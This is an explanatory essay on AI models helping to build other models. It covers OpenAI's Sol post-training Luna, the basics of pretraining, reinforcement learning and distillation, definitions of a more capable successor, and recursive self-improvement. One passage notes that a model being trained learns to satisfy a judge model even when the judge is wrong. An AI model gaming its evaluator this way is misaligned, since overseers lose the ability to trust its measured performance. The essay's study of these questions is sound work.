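# AI that makes smaller models and AI that makes more capable successors

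## How AI models are made, and the parts an AI can play

AI developers now use existing models to help build new ones. An existing model may do as little as write practice questions or as much as run a whole training job. The new model may be weaker or stronger than the one that helped make it, and public discussion often doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) had introduced them about two weeks earlier as Sol, the flagship; Terra, a mid-priced model; and Luna, a smaller, faster model at a fifth of Sol's price. *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*, from the newsletter firesidealpha, quotes a presenter at the launch saying that Sol had "autonomously post-trained Luna", meaning that Sol had carried out the later stage of Luna's training by itself. Moments later, the presenter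 described this more modestly as having Sol "kick off a post-training job".

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher typed a short prompt into Codex, OpenAI's tool for letting a model write and run code. The researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations (the files that specify a run's settings), pick suitable GPUs (the chips that do the calculation), launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, told viewers that a team of senior researchers might once have done this work.

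On 11 July Jason Liu, also of OpenAI, gave a narrower account, which The Decoder added to its article. He said most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol had to adapt it to the smaller Luna and run the job. Liu still called it a huge deal, because the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. That is about a month of one expert's time, a real saving but a small fraction of what it takes to develop a model.

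Some people outside the company had imagined far more. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which Nikola Jurkovic asked OpenAI whether Sol had only edited a configuration and a scheduling file in a controlled environment, separate from Luna's actual post-training. Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied that Sol had not come close to rebuilding the company's infrastructure or data, but had done much more than press a play button and had completed a task that used to need skilled employees. The reply fits Liu's account well, but it does not show whether the Luna that customers now use came from that run.

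### How training works

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that hold what the model has learned. Training a model means changing these numbers. The mid-sized open model discussed in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) has 27 billion of them.

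Most of the change to a model's parameters happens during pretraining. The parameters start out random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, looks up the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token, and computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −ln(p). A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then calculates which direction each parameter should move to reduce the loss, and moves them all slightly. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these all help it predict text.

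Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained to continue text and little else. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, the model may answer "Lima" or write more quiz questions, because both kinds of continuation are common on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into something that answers requests or works through problems. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who heads Trillium Labs, lists three techniques: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

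Supervised fine-tuning uses much the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on different text. A person or an AI first writes good responses to a set of requests, and the model then learns to predict each response from its request.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so it needs no example responses to copy. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the program adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. If a model tries one maths problem eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.375. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, so each right attempt counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375. The program then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these values. If all eight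 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a unit test for code. Where no such check exists, developers can ask people to compare answers and train a separate reward model to imitate their judgements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning to think at length before they reply, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

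All of this takes compute, the calculation that goes into training or running a model, and the amount varies widely. The researchers in The Rio Times' report used one graphics chip (GPU) for a few hours. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, which it presented in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

To find out whether training has improved a model, developers run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MATH-500, for instance, has 500 maths problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right.

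An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model issues a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before issuing the next command. The loop ends when the task is done or the budget runs out. Sol worked on Luna as an agent inside Codex.

### Four parts in the making of another model

An AI can write training examples. A developer who wants a small model to handle tax questions can ask a large model for ten thousand questions with worked answers, then fine-tune the small one on them. Training a model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. A model can also write its own training data and then train on it, as in SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues described in The Rio Times.

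An AI can also judge answers. Developers can't write a unit test for whether a condolence letter is tactful, but they can show a model two drafts, ask which is better and use its choice as the reward. In the typical recipe Lambert describes, the model being trained repeatedly writes new answers, and a reward model or a language model acting as judge scores them. One weakness is that the model learns to satisfy the judge even when the judge is wrong. According to Axios, OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Supervising might mean grading Astra's answers or watching the training run for faults, so those models may not have acted as judges.

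Once somebody has decided what to train and how, the engineer prepares the configuration, secures the chips, starts the run, reads the logs and repairs whatever breaks. Sol did this kind of work when it adapted a post-training setup to a smaller model. Repair is a large part of the job. OpenAI tests its models on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that Sol scored 68.3% on this test and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 50%. One of the posts collected in Latent Space's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.6 Sol/Terra/Luna, Codex becomes ChatGPT superapp* (2026) describes handing GPT-5.6 an entire reinforcement learning run as routine.

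A researcher decides what to try. A researcher who is told only that a model is poor at long proofs has to work out whether the fault lies in the data, the rewards or the base model, choose an experiment that would distinguish between these causes, and use the result to decide what to do next. Sol's record as a researcher was mixed. OpenAI gave it small base models to improve, with one GPU and five hours for each attempt. OpenAI reports in the system card that Sol and Terra were better than GPT-5.5 at selecting data and carrying out experiments, but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably design and execute full post-training recipes across different base models and goals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

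OpenAI has separate milestones for the two jobs. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Anthropic described a more advanced division of labour in June 2026, according to The Decoder. It said that its Claude models could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This percentage is hard to interpret, though, because the few decisions people kept may have been the ones everything else depended on.

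One AI can play several parts at once, and occasionally it can improve a model without the usual training. In an experiment by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT, summarised by The Rio Times, GPT-6 Astra acted as both researcher and engineer on a small model far less capable than itself. Instead of training the model, Astra directly edited 0.016% of its weights, which raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

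### Sol's part, and Luna's limits

According to Liu, Sol acted as Luna's engineer. Sol made some choices in finding configurations and picking GPUs, but within a recipe that OpenAI had already worked out. Nothing in OpenAI's launch announcement indicates that Sol wrote Luna's training examples or judged its answers. The system card's general description of GPT-5.6's training data lists public internet text, material from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. One of the sceptics quoted by Latent Space guessed that in such cases Sol adds graders, reward rules and small configurations to OpenAI's existing system. Even if that is right, writing the code for a grader is still engineering, and another model may do the grading.

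Luna scores lower than Sol on every benchmark for which OpenAI's launch announcement gives both scores. The gap is narrow in some kinds of programming (62.7% against 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks) and wide in hard mathematics (58.5% against 83% on the top tier of the FrontierMath benchmark). On OpenAI's internal index of self-improvement skills, Luna scored 41.9% and Sol 57.9%, so Luna would presumably do worse engineering work on the next model than Sol did on Luna. These lower scores don't mean Sol failed, because OpenAI wanted a fast, cheap model and got one.

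Much of what limited Luna was set before Sol started. OpenAI had already pretrained the base model and had most of the post-training setup in its files. If the same researcher had assigned Sol a much larger base model, the result might have outscored Sol, but Sol's contribution would still have been a few weeks of skilled engineering. A finished model's strength is therefore a poor measure of how much its AI engineer contributed. Sol made a model weaker than itself from components that people had prepared. What would it have taken to make a stronger one, and how much of that could Sol have provided?

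## What counts as a successor more capable than its creator

Whether an AI has built a better model depends on what the new model is compared with. Luna could have been far better than its base model, and even than anything OpenAI's staff would have made from it, and still have been well behind Sol.

Three terms distinguish these comparisons. The creator is the AI system that did a stated part of the work. The starting model is the model, often a raw base model, that the creator set out to improve. A reference model is one that a human team built, used as a standard for judging what the creator produced.

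### Three comparisons in one table

In a hypothetical case, a company gives a large model (the creator) a small base model and a week of compute, and asks it to make the best assistant it can. A human team has already made an assistant from the same base model with the same compute. The company then tests the creator, the base model and both assistants on three sets of tasks, and records the percentage each gets right.

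| Model | Maths problems | Software repairs | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Human-built reference model | 48 | 35 | 30 |
| New model | 55 | 41 | 33 |
| Creator | 82 | 70 | 64 |

In maths, the new model scores 43 points higher than its starting model and 7 points higher than the human team's model, but 27 points lower than the AI that created it. It trails its creator by even more on the other two tasks. The AI therefore outdid human experts at building a model, but it did not build a model more capable than itself.

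The gain over the starting model shows that the training worked, which may be a modest achievement if that model was a raw base model. The lead over the reference model is evidence of the creator's skill as an engineer and researcher. But the creator's models could beat the reference model every time without being as capable as the creator, because a small base model and a week of compute limit what anyone can make. Only the comparison with the creator shows whether an AI has made something more capable than itself.

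When a model writes training data and then trains on it, the creator is also the starting model, so any gain over the starting model is also a gain over the creator. Much of the research on self-improving systems works this way. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that, of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested the result on tasks not used to choose which changes to keep. In the rest, some of the reported gain may come from picking the version that happened to do well on the test.

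### Capability as a profile

Suppose the company tries again with a bigger base model, and the new model scores 90 in maths, 70 in software repairs and 50 on research questions. It beats the creator in maths, ties with it in repairs and loses in research. Its average is 70 and the creator's is 72, so the creator seems slightly better. But there is no single correct way to weight the three scores, and if maths counts double, the new model leads by 75 to 74.5.

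It is therefore safer to treat capability as a profile of a model's scores on many tasks at stated budgets. One profile dominates another if its scores are at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. The creator dominates the company's first model, but neither the creator nor the second model dominates the other. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

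If one model must beat another on every task to rank above it, most pairs of models are unranked once the list of tasks is long. If a fair coin toss decided each of ten tasks, one model would win all ten in only 2 of 1,024 cases. Clean sweeps are more common than that in practice, because a model that scores higher on one task tends to score higher on others, but each added task gives the weaker model another chance to win at least one.

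Budgets complicate the ranking further, even within a single task. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a system's "grasp" of a task as the performance it can reach at each work budget, with a fixed information allowance. Work is the computation the system spends, counted by an agreed rule. The information allowance, λ, limits the length of any extra input, such as a hint. If w(q, λ) is the least work the system needs to reach performance level q within that allowance, its grasp at budget b is the set of all levels q for which w(q, λ) ≤ b.

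One system's grasp dominates another's if the system needs no more work than the other to reach any level the other reaches. Sunehag's version allows ties at every level, so two identical systems dominate each other. Two systems are incomparable if one reaches 60% with less work and the other reaches 90% with less work. Luna and Sol may be such a pair, since a customer with a few cents to spend may get further with Luna, which is cheaper.

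One of Sunehag's examples shows how much an unequal budget can distort a comparison. One model answers a question correctly on 10% of attempts and another on 40%, and every attempt costs the same. The weaker model needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one right answer, and the stronger one needs 5. If a tester gave the weaker model 22 attempts and the stronger one a single attempt, and used a verifier to pick out any correct answer, the weaker model would succeed 90% of the time and the stronger one 40%.

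Hints have a similar effect, so the information a system is given has to stay fixed. A program that searches for a secret string of 20 binary digits may have to test all 1,048,576 candidates. If it is given the first ten digits, it needs at most 1,024 tests, even though it is no better at searching.

The tester also has to decide what belongs to each system. A language model often runs inside a controller, a program that builds its prompts, checks its drafts and decides whether to try again. If the controller counts as part of the system, the drafts and checks are the system's own work, but if only the weights count, the controller's prompts are outside help. Sunehag points out that people use both senses when they say that a model knows something, and whether the claim is true can depend on which sense they mean. Sol worked on Luna from inside Codex, so the creator was Sol together with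 its tools. Testing Luna without tools against Sol with tools would reveal little about how their weights compare.

### The definition and its conditions

A model counts as a more capable successor if it outperforms its creator across a broad range of tasks when both have the same tools and budget, and if the improvement would not have occurred without the creator's work. Each part of this definition can be disputed.

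A successor counts as more capable than its creator if it outperforms the AI that made it. It is also worth reporting how the successor compares with a reference model, because a laboratory deciding whether to hand research over to AI might care about how the AI compares with human teams. An AI that matched the laboratory's best researchers would transform the business even if every model it made were smaller than itself. But the comparison with a reference model measures skill at a given job, and it can't show that the AI can produce a model more capable than itself. If several AIs did the work, the successor should be compared with the strongest one whose contribution mattered. Otherwise a laboratory could claim success by naming an old, weak assistant as the creator.

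The successor's gain must be broad, though "broad" has no exact threshold. The definition doesn't require the successor to match or beat its creator on every task, because a model that improved on 99 tasks and slipped by a point on the hundredth would then fail. A workable test would fix the list of tasks in advance, require gains in most areas and specify how large a loss is acceptable. Researchers will disagree about the list, but if the results for each task are published, each of them can apply a different one. The tasks also have to match the claim. Chen and colleagues use the term "scope gap" for a claim about open-ended domains that rests on tests a program can score.

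The comparison gives the successor and its creator the same budgets and tools. This rule could penalise an important advance, because developers may have built the successor to make good use of long computation or of a tool that its creator handles badly. Testing both models at several budgets answers most of this objection. The results will show if the successor pulls ahead only when each model has an hour of computation, and a model that makes better use of a shared tool will get credit for that. Choosing a unit for the budget is harder, because a bigger model does more calculation per token, so equal numbers of tokens favour it. Sunehag treats tokens and money as practical proxies for work, but how they relate to that work depends on how the system runs.

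One condition is that the gain depends on the creator's work. To judge this, the successor should be compared with what the same staff would have produced with their existing recipe, from the same starting model, with the same compute and by the same deadline. The comparison has to be this narrow because nobody can rerun history without the AI, and people might have made the same discovery a year later, so a strict reading would give the creator no credit. The creator will usually be responsible for part of the gain. Experiments can estimate that part by running the project with and without the creator's contribution, although few laboratories would pay for a second frontier training run.

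### Four hard cases

A laboratory might tell its best model to repeat an existing training recipe with ten times the compute, and get a model that beats its creator at nearly everything, even at equal cost per task. As with a Luna built on a larger base model, the creator would deserve little of the credit, because a short script could have launched the same run. It would deserve more if the run kept failing and it found a fault that the staff could not have found in time. Some of the gain would then depend on the creator's work, and the new model could reasonably be called a more capable successor.

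A specialized system is easier to judge. If a language model writes a program that trains a chess engine, and the engine beats the language model at chess, the language model has made something better than itself at one task, as human programmers have done for decades. But the engine can't draft a contract or repair a web server, so it falls far short of the breadth condition.

Better tools raise the boundary problem again. An AI may write itself a new controller that tests each draft before submitting it, and may then score higher with it. If the boundary includes the controller, the old system has created a new one, but if it includes only the weights, there is no new model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) would class this as persistent adaptation, in which a system carries changes into later tasks without necessarily altering the procedure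 that generates and selects those changes. The controller can be a valuable improvement, but it is not a successor model, because the old setup would perform just as well if given the same controller.

An experiment from November 2026 is the most instructive of the four cases, because the creator gave a small model an ability that it plainly lacked. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent in Anthropic's Claude Code, to write exact multiplication into the weights of two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. The agent worked on the weights directly, as in the experiment with GPT-6 Astra, but it left the original weights unchanged and added new parts to the existing layers. These were attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which calculate with it. Each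 part had a gate that stayed at zero unless the prompt had the expected form.

The agent studied the model's weights, designed a circuit, simulated it in Python, installed it and checked the result. It had 12 hours and 50 passes through the model, each covering up to 512 prompts. It could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits. For longer numbers, it could request an accuracy score for each length, without seeing any of the problems.

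Rivadeneira Quintero describes an addition circuit from an earlier stage of the project. A head first checks that the prompt has the right wording. Other heads measure how long the two numbers are, and the next layer uses that length to fetch the pair of digits in the current column. Two further layers work out the carry, and the last one raises the score of the correct digit. In effect, the agent had built the schoolbook method of addition into the weights. A run of five to eight columns that each sum to nine can break the carry, although random test problems rarely contain one.

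For multiplication, the agent completed five sessions on each model, and all ten produced a working implant. On a sealed test of lengths the original models could not handle, up to 20 digits, the implants scored 100% in both models. The originals scored 0.3% (Qwen) and 3.7% (Gemma) even when reasoning step by step. A LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, reached at most 2.1% with the same number of examples. Two of the ten implants had small side effects, and one of these lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 2.2 points.

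The agent also wrote modules for six of the 24 subtasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Together, the modules raised Qwen's overall score from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 scored by a Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters. Qwen's results on the other 18 subtasks and its answers to 15,845 questions from five other tests did not change. Rivadeneira Quintero concludes that the models gained "specific capabilities, not general ability".

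The modified Qwen beat its starting model and, on this benchmark, a larger model that people had built. It did not become a more capable successor to Claude Opus 5.5, because six puzzle types and multiplication are far from a broad range of tasks. The agent also had Python, which multiplies 20-digit numbers exactly, so the small model has no advantage at multiplication when both have the same tools. Without tools, it might outdo its creator at long multiplication, which would make it a specialist like the chess engine.

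How much credit the agent deserves also varies by task. For multiplication, it worked from a manual that recorded a design from earlier development sessions, so the ten sessions tested whether it could reliably build a documented circuit. For two of the puzzle types, the manual stated only what to compute, and the agent designed the circuit itself. The sessions on those puzzles are better evidence that it can invent a circuit, although three of the twenty ran out of time without producing a module.

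### One successor or a series of them

An AI could make one successor more capable than itself, and the process could stop there. Recursive self-improvement is a sequence in which each AI helps build a successor that is better at building the next. It therefore depends specifically on the ability to improve AI systems.

Sunehag says a round of improvement has positive recursive gain if the producer helped make its successor, and the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Suppose model A uses 1,000 GPU-hours to make B, which is better than A by some agreed amount. If B can make a model that much better than itself in 800 GPU-hours, the gain is positive. If B needs 1,300, there is no recursive gain by this measure, even though B may meet every condition for a more capable successor. Sunehag reserves the term recursive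 self-improvement for a chain in which the gain stays positive from one generation to the next.

If the first improvement takes w₀ computing steps and each later improvement of the same size takes at least one step fewer, the number of steps can fall at most w₀ − 1 times before it reaches one. A longer chain requires larger improvements or some other change to these conditions.

The word "comparable" is the weak point of this definition, because it isn't obvious which improvements should count as equal. Going from 60% to 65% on a test removes an eighth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. The figure of 1,300 GPU-hours also doesn't prove that B is a worse researcher than A, since B had the harder job of improving on a better model. Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, which compares what the earlier and later improvers produce when given the same starting system and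 budget. Only four of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure had made such a comparison.

The result can also depend on whether one counts human work or machine work. If A's project took 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 GPU-hours, and B's took 20 hours and 5,000 GPU-hours, human work fell while machine work rose. If researchers' time had been the bottleneck, improvements could arrive sooner even though each one required more computation.

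Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, draws an older distinction between weak self-improvement, which optimises an existing design, and strong or recursive self-improvement, which can repeatedly replace the design with a completely different one. Using a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, to optimise itself is weak self-improvement. The first round might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more rounds the gains stop. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, place virtually all current language models and agents in the weak category, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

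The best-known recent scale is the five-level one in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures designed by engineers. At the next level, it chooses how to upgrade itself. Higher up, it decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At the top level, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves.

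These levels measure an AI's control over the process, so they do not rank the resulting models. An AI at the lowest level could follow a human recipe and produce a model far more capable than itself, as in the case of the larger training run, while one near the top could spend months revising its own methods and produce something worse. Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), L4 can mean that an AI designs, tunes and repairs low-level computing routines after someone has set the targets. L3, the top level in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), requires controlled evidence that a revised improver produces larger gains from the same starting point.

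Companies' definitions of recursive self-improvement vary just as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, described a system whose improvements to itself make it capable of further improvements. That wording emphasises the feedback between rounds and doesn't mention full autonomy. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the Japanese company Sakana AI calls itself one of the earliest laboratories developing recursive self-improvement technology. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that it has not happened yet, since a company can develop a technology for years before it works. Sol's work on Luna would not qualify under Anthropic's definition, because people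 supplied the base model and most of the recipe. It could still count as a small contribution under the definition in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which covers any process in which AI aids its own research and development and the improved systems then aid it further.

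## Distillation and compression: making a smaller model from a larger one

Distillation and compression are two established ways to make a small model from a large one. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the large model, the teacher. Compression shrinks the large model itself by removing parts of it or storing its numbers less precisely. Engineers used both methods before AI agents could run training jobs, and they often combine them. The small model typically costs far less to run than the large one and scores somewhat lower on benchmarks.

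### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "She poured the coffee into a cup." In ordinary pretraining, the loss at the last word depends only on the probability the model gave to "cup", not on how it divided the rest among other words such as "mug" and "shoe". A large, well-trained model will give "mug" a much higher probability than "shoe", and a student with access to those probabilities can learn from them too.

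Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and usual form. In their example, a good image classifier will hardly ever mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The relative probabilities of the wrong answers reveal a lot about how the large model generalises.

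A language model first gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. If the teacher's logits for "cup", "mug" and "shoe" are 4, 2 and 0, and we ignore all other words, the softmax gives these probabilities:

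| Word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| mug | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| shoe | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The order of the words is the same at both temperatures, but at 4 the less likely words have enough probability to influence training. A higher temperature helps most when the teacher is nearly certain. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 it may be the other way round. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s, but at temperature 1 the probabilities are too small to affect the loss much. But a very high temperature makes the student match very low logits, which may be mostly noise. In their experiments, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best for the smallest students.

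The student computes its own probabilities, q, at the same temperature. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from the teacher's p:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If the student assigns the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the divergence is 0.18. The slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, which is −0.27 for "cup", +0.18 for "mug" and +0.08 for "shoe". Training moves each logit against its slope, so it raises the logit for "cup" and lowers the other two. Once q equals p, every slope is zero and training on this example no longer changes the logits.

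Developers can combine the soft-target loss with the ordinary loss on the word that actually came next. The gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T², where T is the temperature, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-target loss by T² to keep the two losses in balance.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74. The large network had trained on shifted copies of the images, and the small one gained some of the benefit without training on any shifted images.

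In a second experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits indicated how much each image resembled a 3. Most of its errors on threes occurred because one parameter made it answer "3" too rarely. After the researchers raised this parameter, it recognised 996. They chose the increase that worked best on the test itself, so 996 somewhat overstates its accuracy, but 877 is still impressive for a digit the student had never trained on.

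### Training on text, and correcting the student's own attempts

A customer who pays to use a model often gets its text but not its full probabilities. The simplest form of distillation, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers, needs only the text. In the coffee example, the teacher would write "cup" about 87 times in 100 and "mug" about 12 times. Over many samples, the student's average loss is lowest when it gives the words the same probabilities. This takes more examples than training on the full probabilities, because each sample shows only one of the words the teacher could have chosen.

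A student that trains only on the teacher's writing, whether it copies the text or the probabilities, does not practice continuing its own writing, mistakes included, as it must in use. If each token it writes has a 1% chance of being one the teacher would not have written, fewer than one in a hundred of its 500-token answers will stay entirely within the kind of text it trained on.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then computes its own probabilities for every token in them. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the student as determining where the supervision applies and the teacher as supplying the target at each point. The usual objective is the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's.

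According to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), on-policy distillation works like reinforcement learning with a reward for each token, equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student chose a token that it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the reward is +1.1. Reinforcement learning with a verifier often gives one reward for a whole answer, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. The paper also describes a version with several specialist teachers, in which a routing rule sends each question to the teacher for its subject.

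The direction of the divergence matters when a student is too small to match its teacher. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.49 to each of two good ways to start a proof and 0.02 to a bad one. One student assigns 0.98 to one of the good starts and 0.01 to each of the other two options. Another student assigns one third to each of the three.

| Student's probabilities (good, bad, good) | KL(p‖q), forward | KL(q‖p), reverse |
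|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The forward divergence strongly favours the second student, which covers both good starts but begins badly a third of the time. The reverse divergence narrowly favours the first. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls these tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking, respectively. For a small model that has to solve problems, one dependable method may be more useful than rough versions of several.

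### Why the teacher is normally the ceiling

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best possible student under this objective copies the teacher's probabilities exactly. If the teacher is wrong about the coffee and "mug" is the better word, a student that gives "mug" 0.9 still has a higher loss than one that repeats the teacher's 0.12. Training will therefore push the student back towards the teacher's error.

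Reversing the divergence doesn't move this minimum, and neither does using other measures of mismatch. For example, NVIDIA used a Jaccard loss in one of its 2026 models. This loss adds up the smaller of the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token, divides by the sum of the larger ones, and subtracts the result from 1. It is 0.42 for the student with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and zero for an exact copy of the teacher.

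The argument assumes that the student trains only on the teacher's outputs. Hinton and colleagues often got better results by adding the correct labels, which came from outside the teacher and could correct its mistakes. The argument also assumes that the developer uses the outputs unfiltered. If the developer uses a verifier to remove wrong answers, the student learns from better answers than the teacher ordinarily produces.

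A further assumption is that training gets close to the minimum. A student that is too small or stops training early will differ from its teacher, and some of the differences could be improvements. A student may also retain some knowledge from before distillation that its teacher lacks. Students sometimes beat their teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), one did so on a logic-puzzle test after the researchers changed the objective, while plain on-policy distillation stayed below the teacher.

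A student can outperform a single model of its own size and still fall short of its teacher when the teacher is an average of several models. For a speech recognition system, Hinton and colleagues trained ten models of the same design and averaged their predictions. A single baseline model classified 58.9% of the sound frames correctly, and the average of the ten 61.1%. A student of the same size as the baseline, trained on the averaged predictions, reached 60.8%, clearly better than the baseline but slightly below its teacher.

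### How much distillation saves

Apple researchers and a colleague at Oxford measured how a student's results depend on its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted an equation for the student's loss on new text, which in shortened form is:

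L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's, N the student's parameter count and D the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g grows as the teacher improves and also depends on how well the student would have done with ordinary training. The equation matched the measurements to within about 1%.

If the student is large enough and trains for long enough, the part in brackets shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. This is the ceiling again, but it isn't independent proof, because Busbridge and colleagues chose an equation with this property. In some of their runs, the student did slightly better than the teacher.

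A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Suppose, with invented figures, that one teacher has a loss of 2.3 and a stronger one has a loss of 2.2. If the student's loss is 0.2 higher than the first teacher's but 0.35 higher than the second's, switching to the stronger teacher raises the student's loss from 2.50 to 2.55. Busbridge and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments. As teachers improved, they became harder for students to imitate, and eventually the added difficulty outweighed the benefit of a better teacher.

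A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on their size. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best teacher changes with the student's training budget. A very capable AI making a small model may therefore get a better result by using a teacher weaker than itself.

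A small model can also be trained directly on ordinary text, without a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that this works at least as well as distillation when there is enough data or compute. Distillation is the better choice only below a certain amount of student training, which rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A company that wants one small model and has no teacher should therefore train it directly. These findings come from pretraining on English web text and may not carry over to post-training for reasoning.

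In post-training, the savings can be very large. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes four stages of training for the flagship models. The models first learned from worked solutions, then went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then learned to answer with or without long reasoning, and finally went through a broader round of reinforcement learning. In the second stage, 170 training steps raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1.

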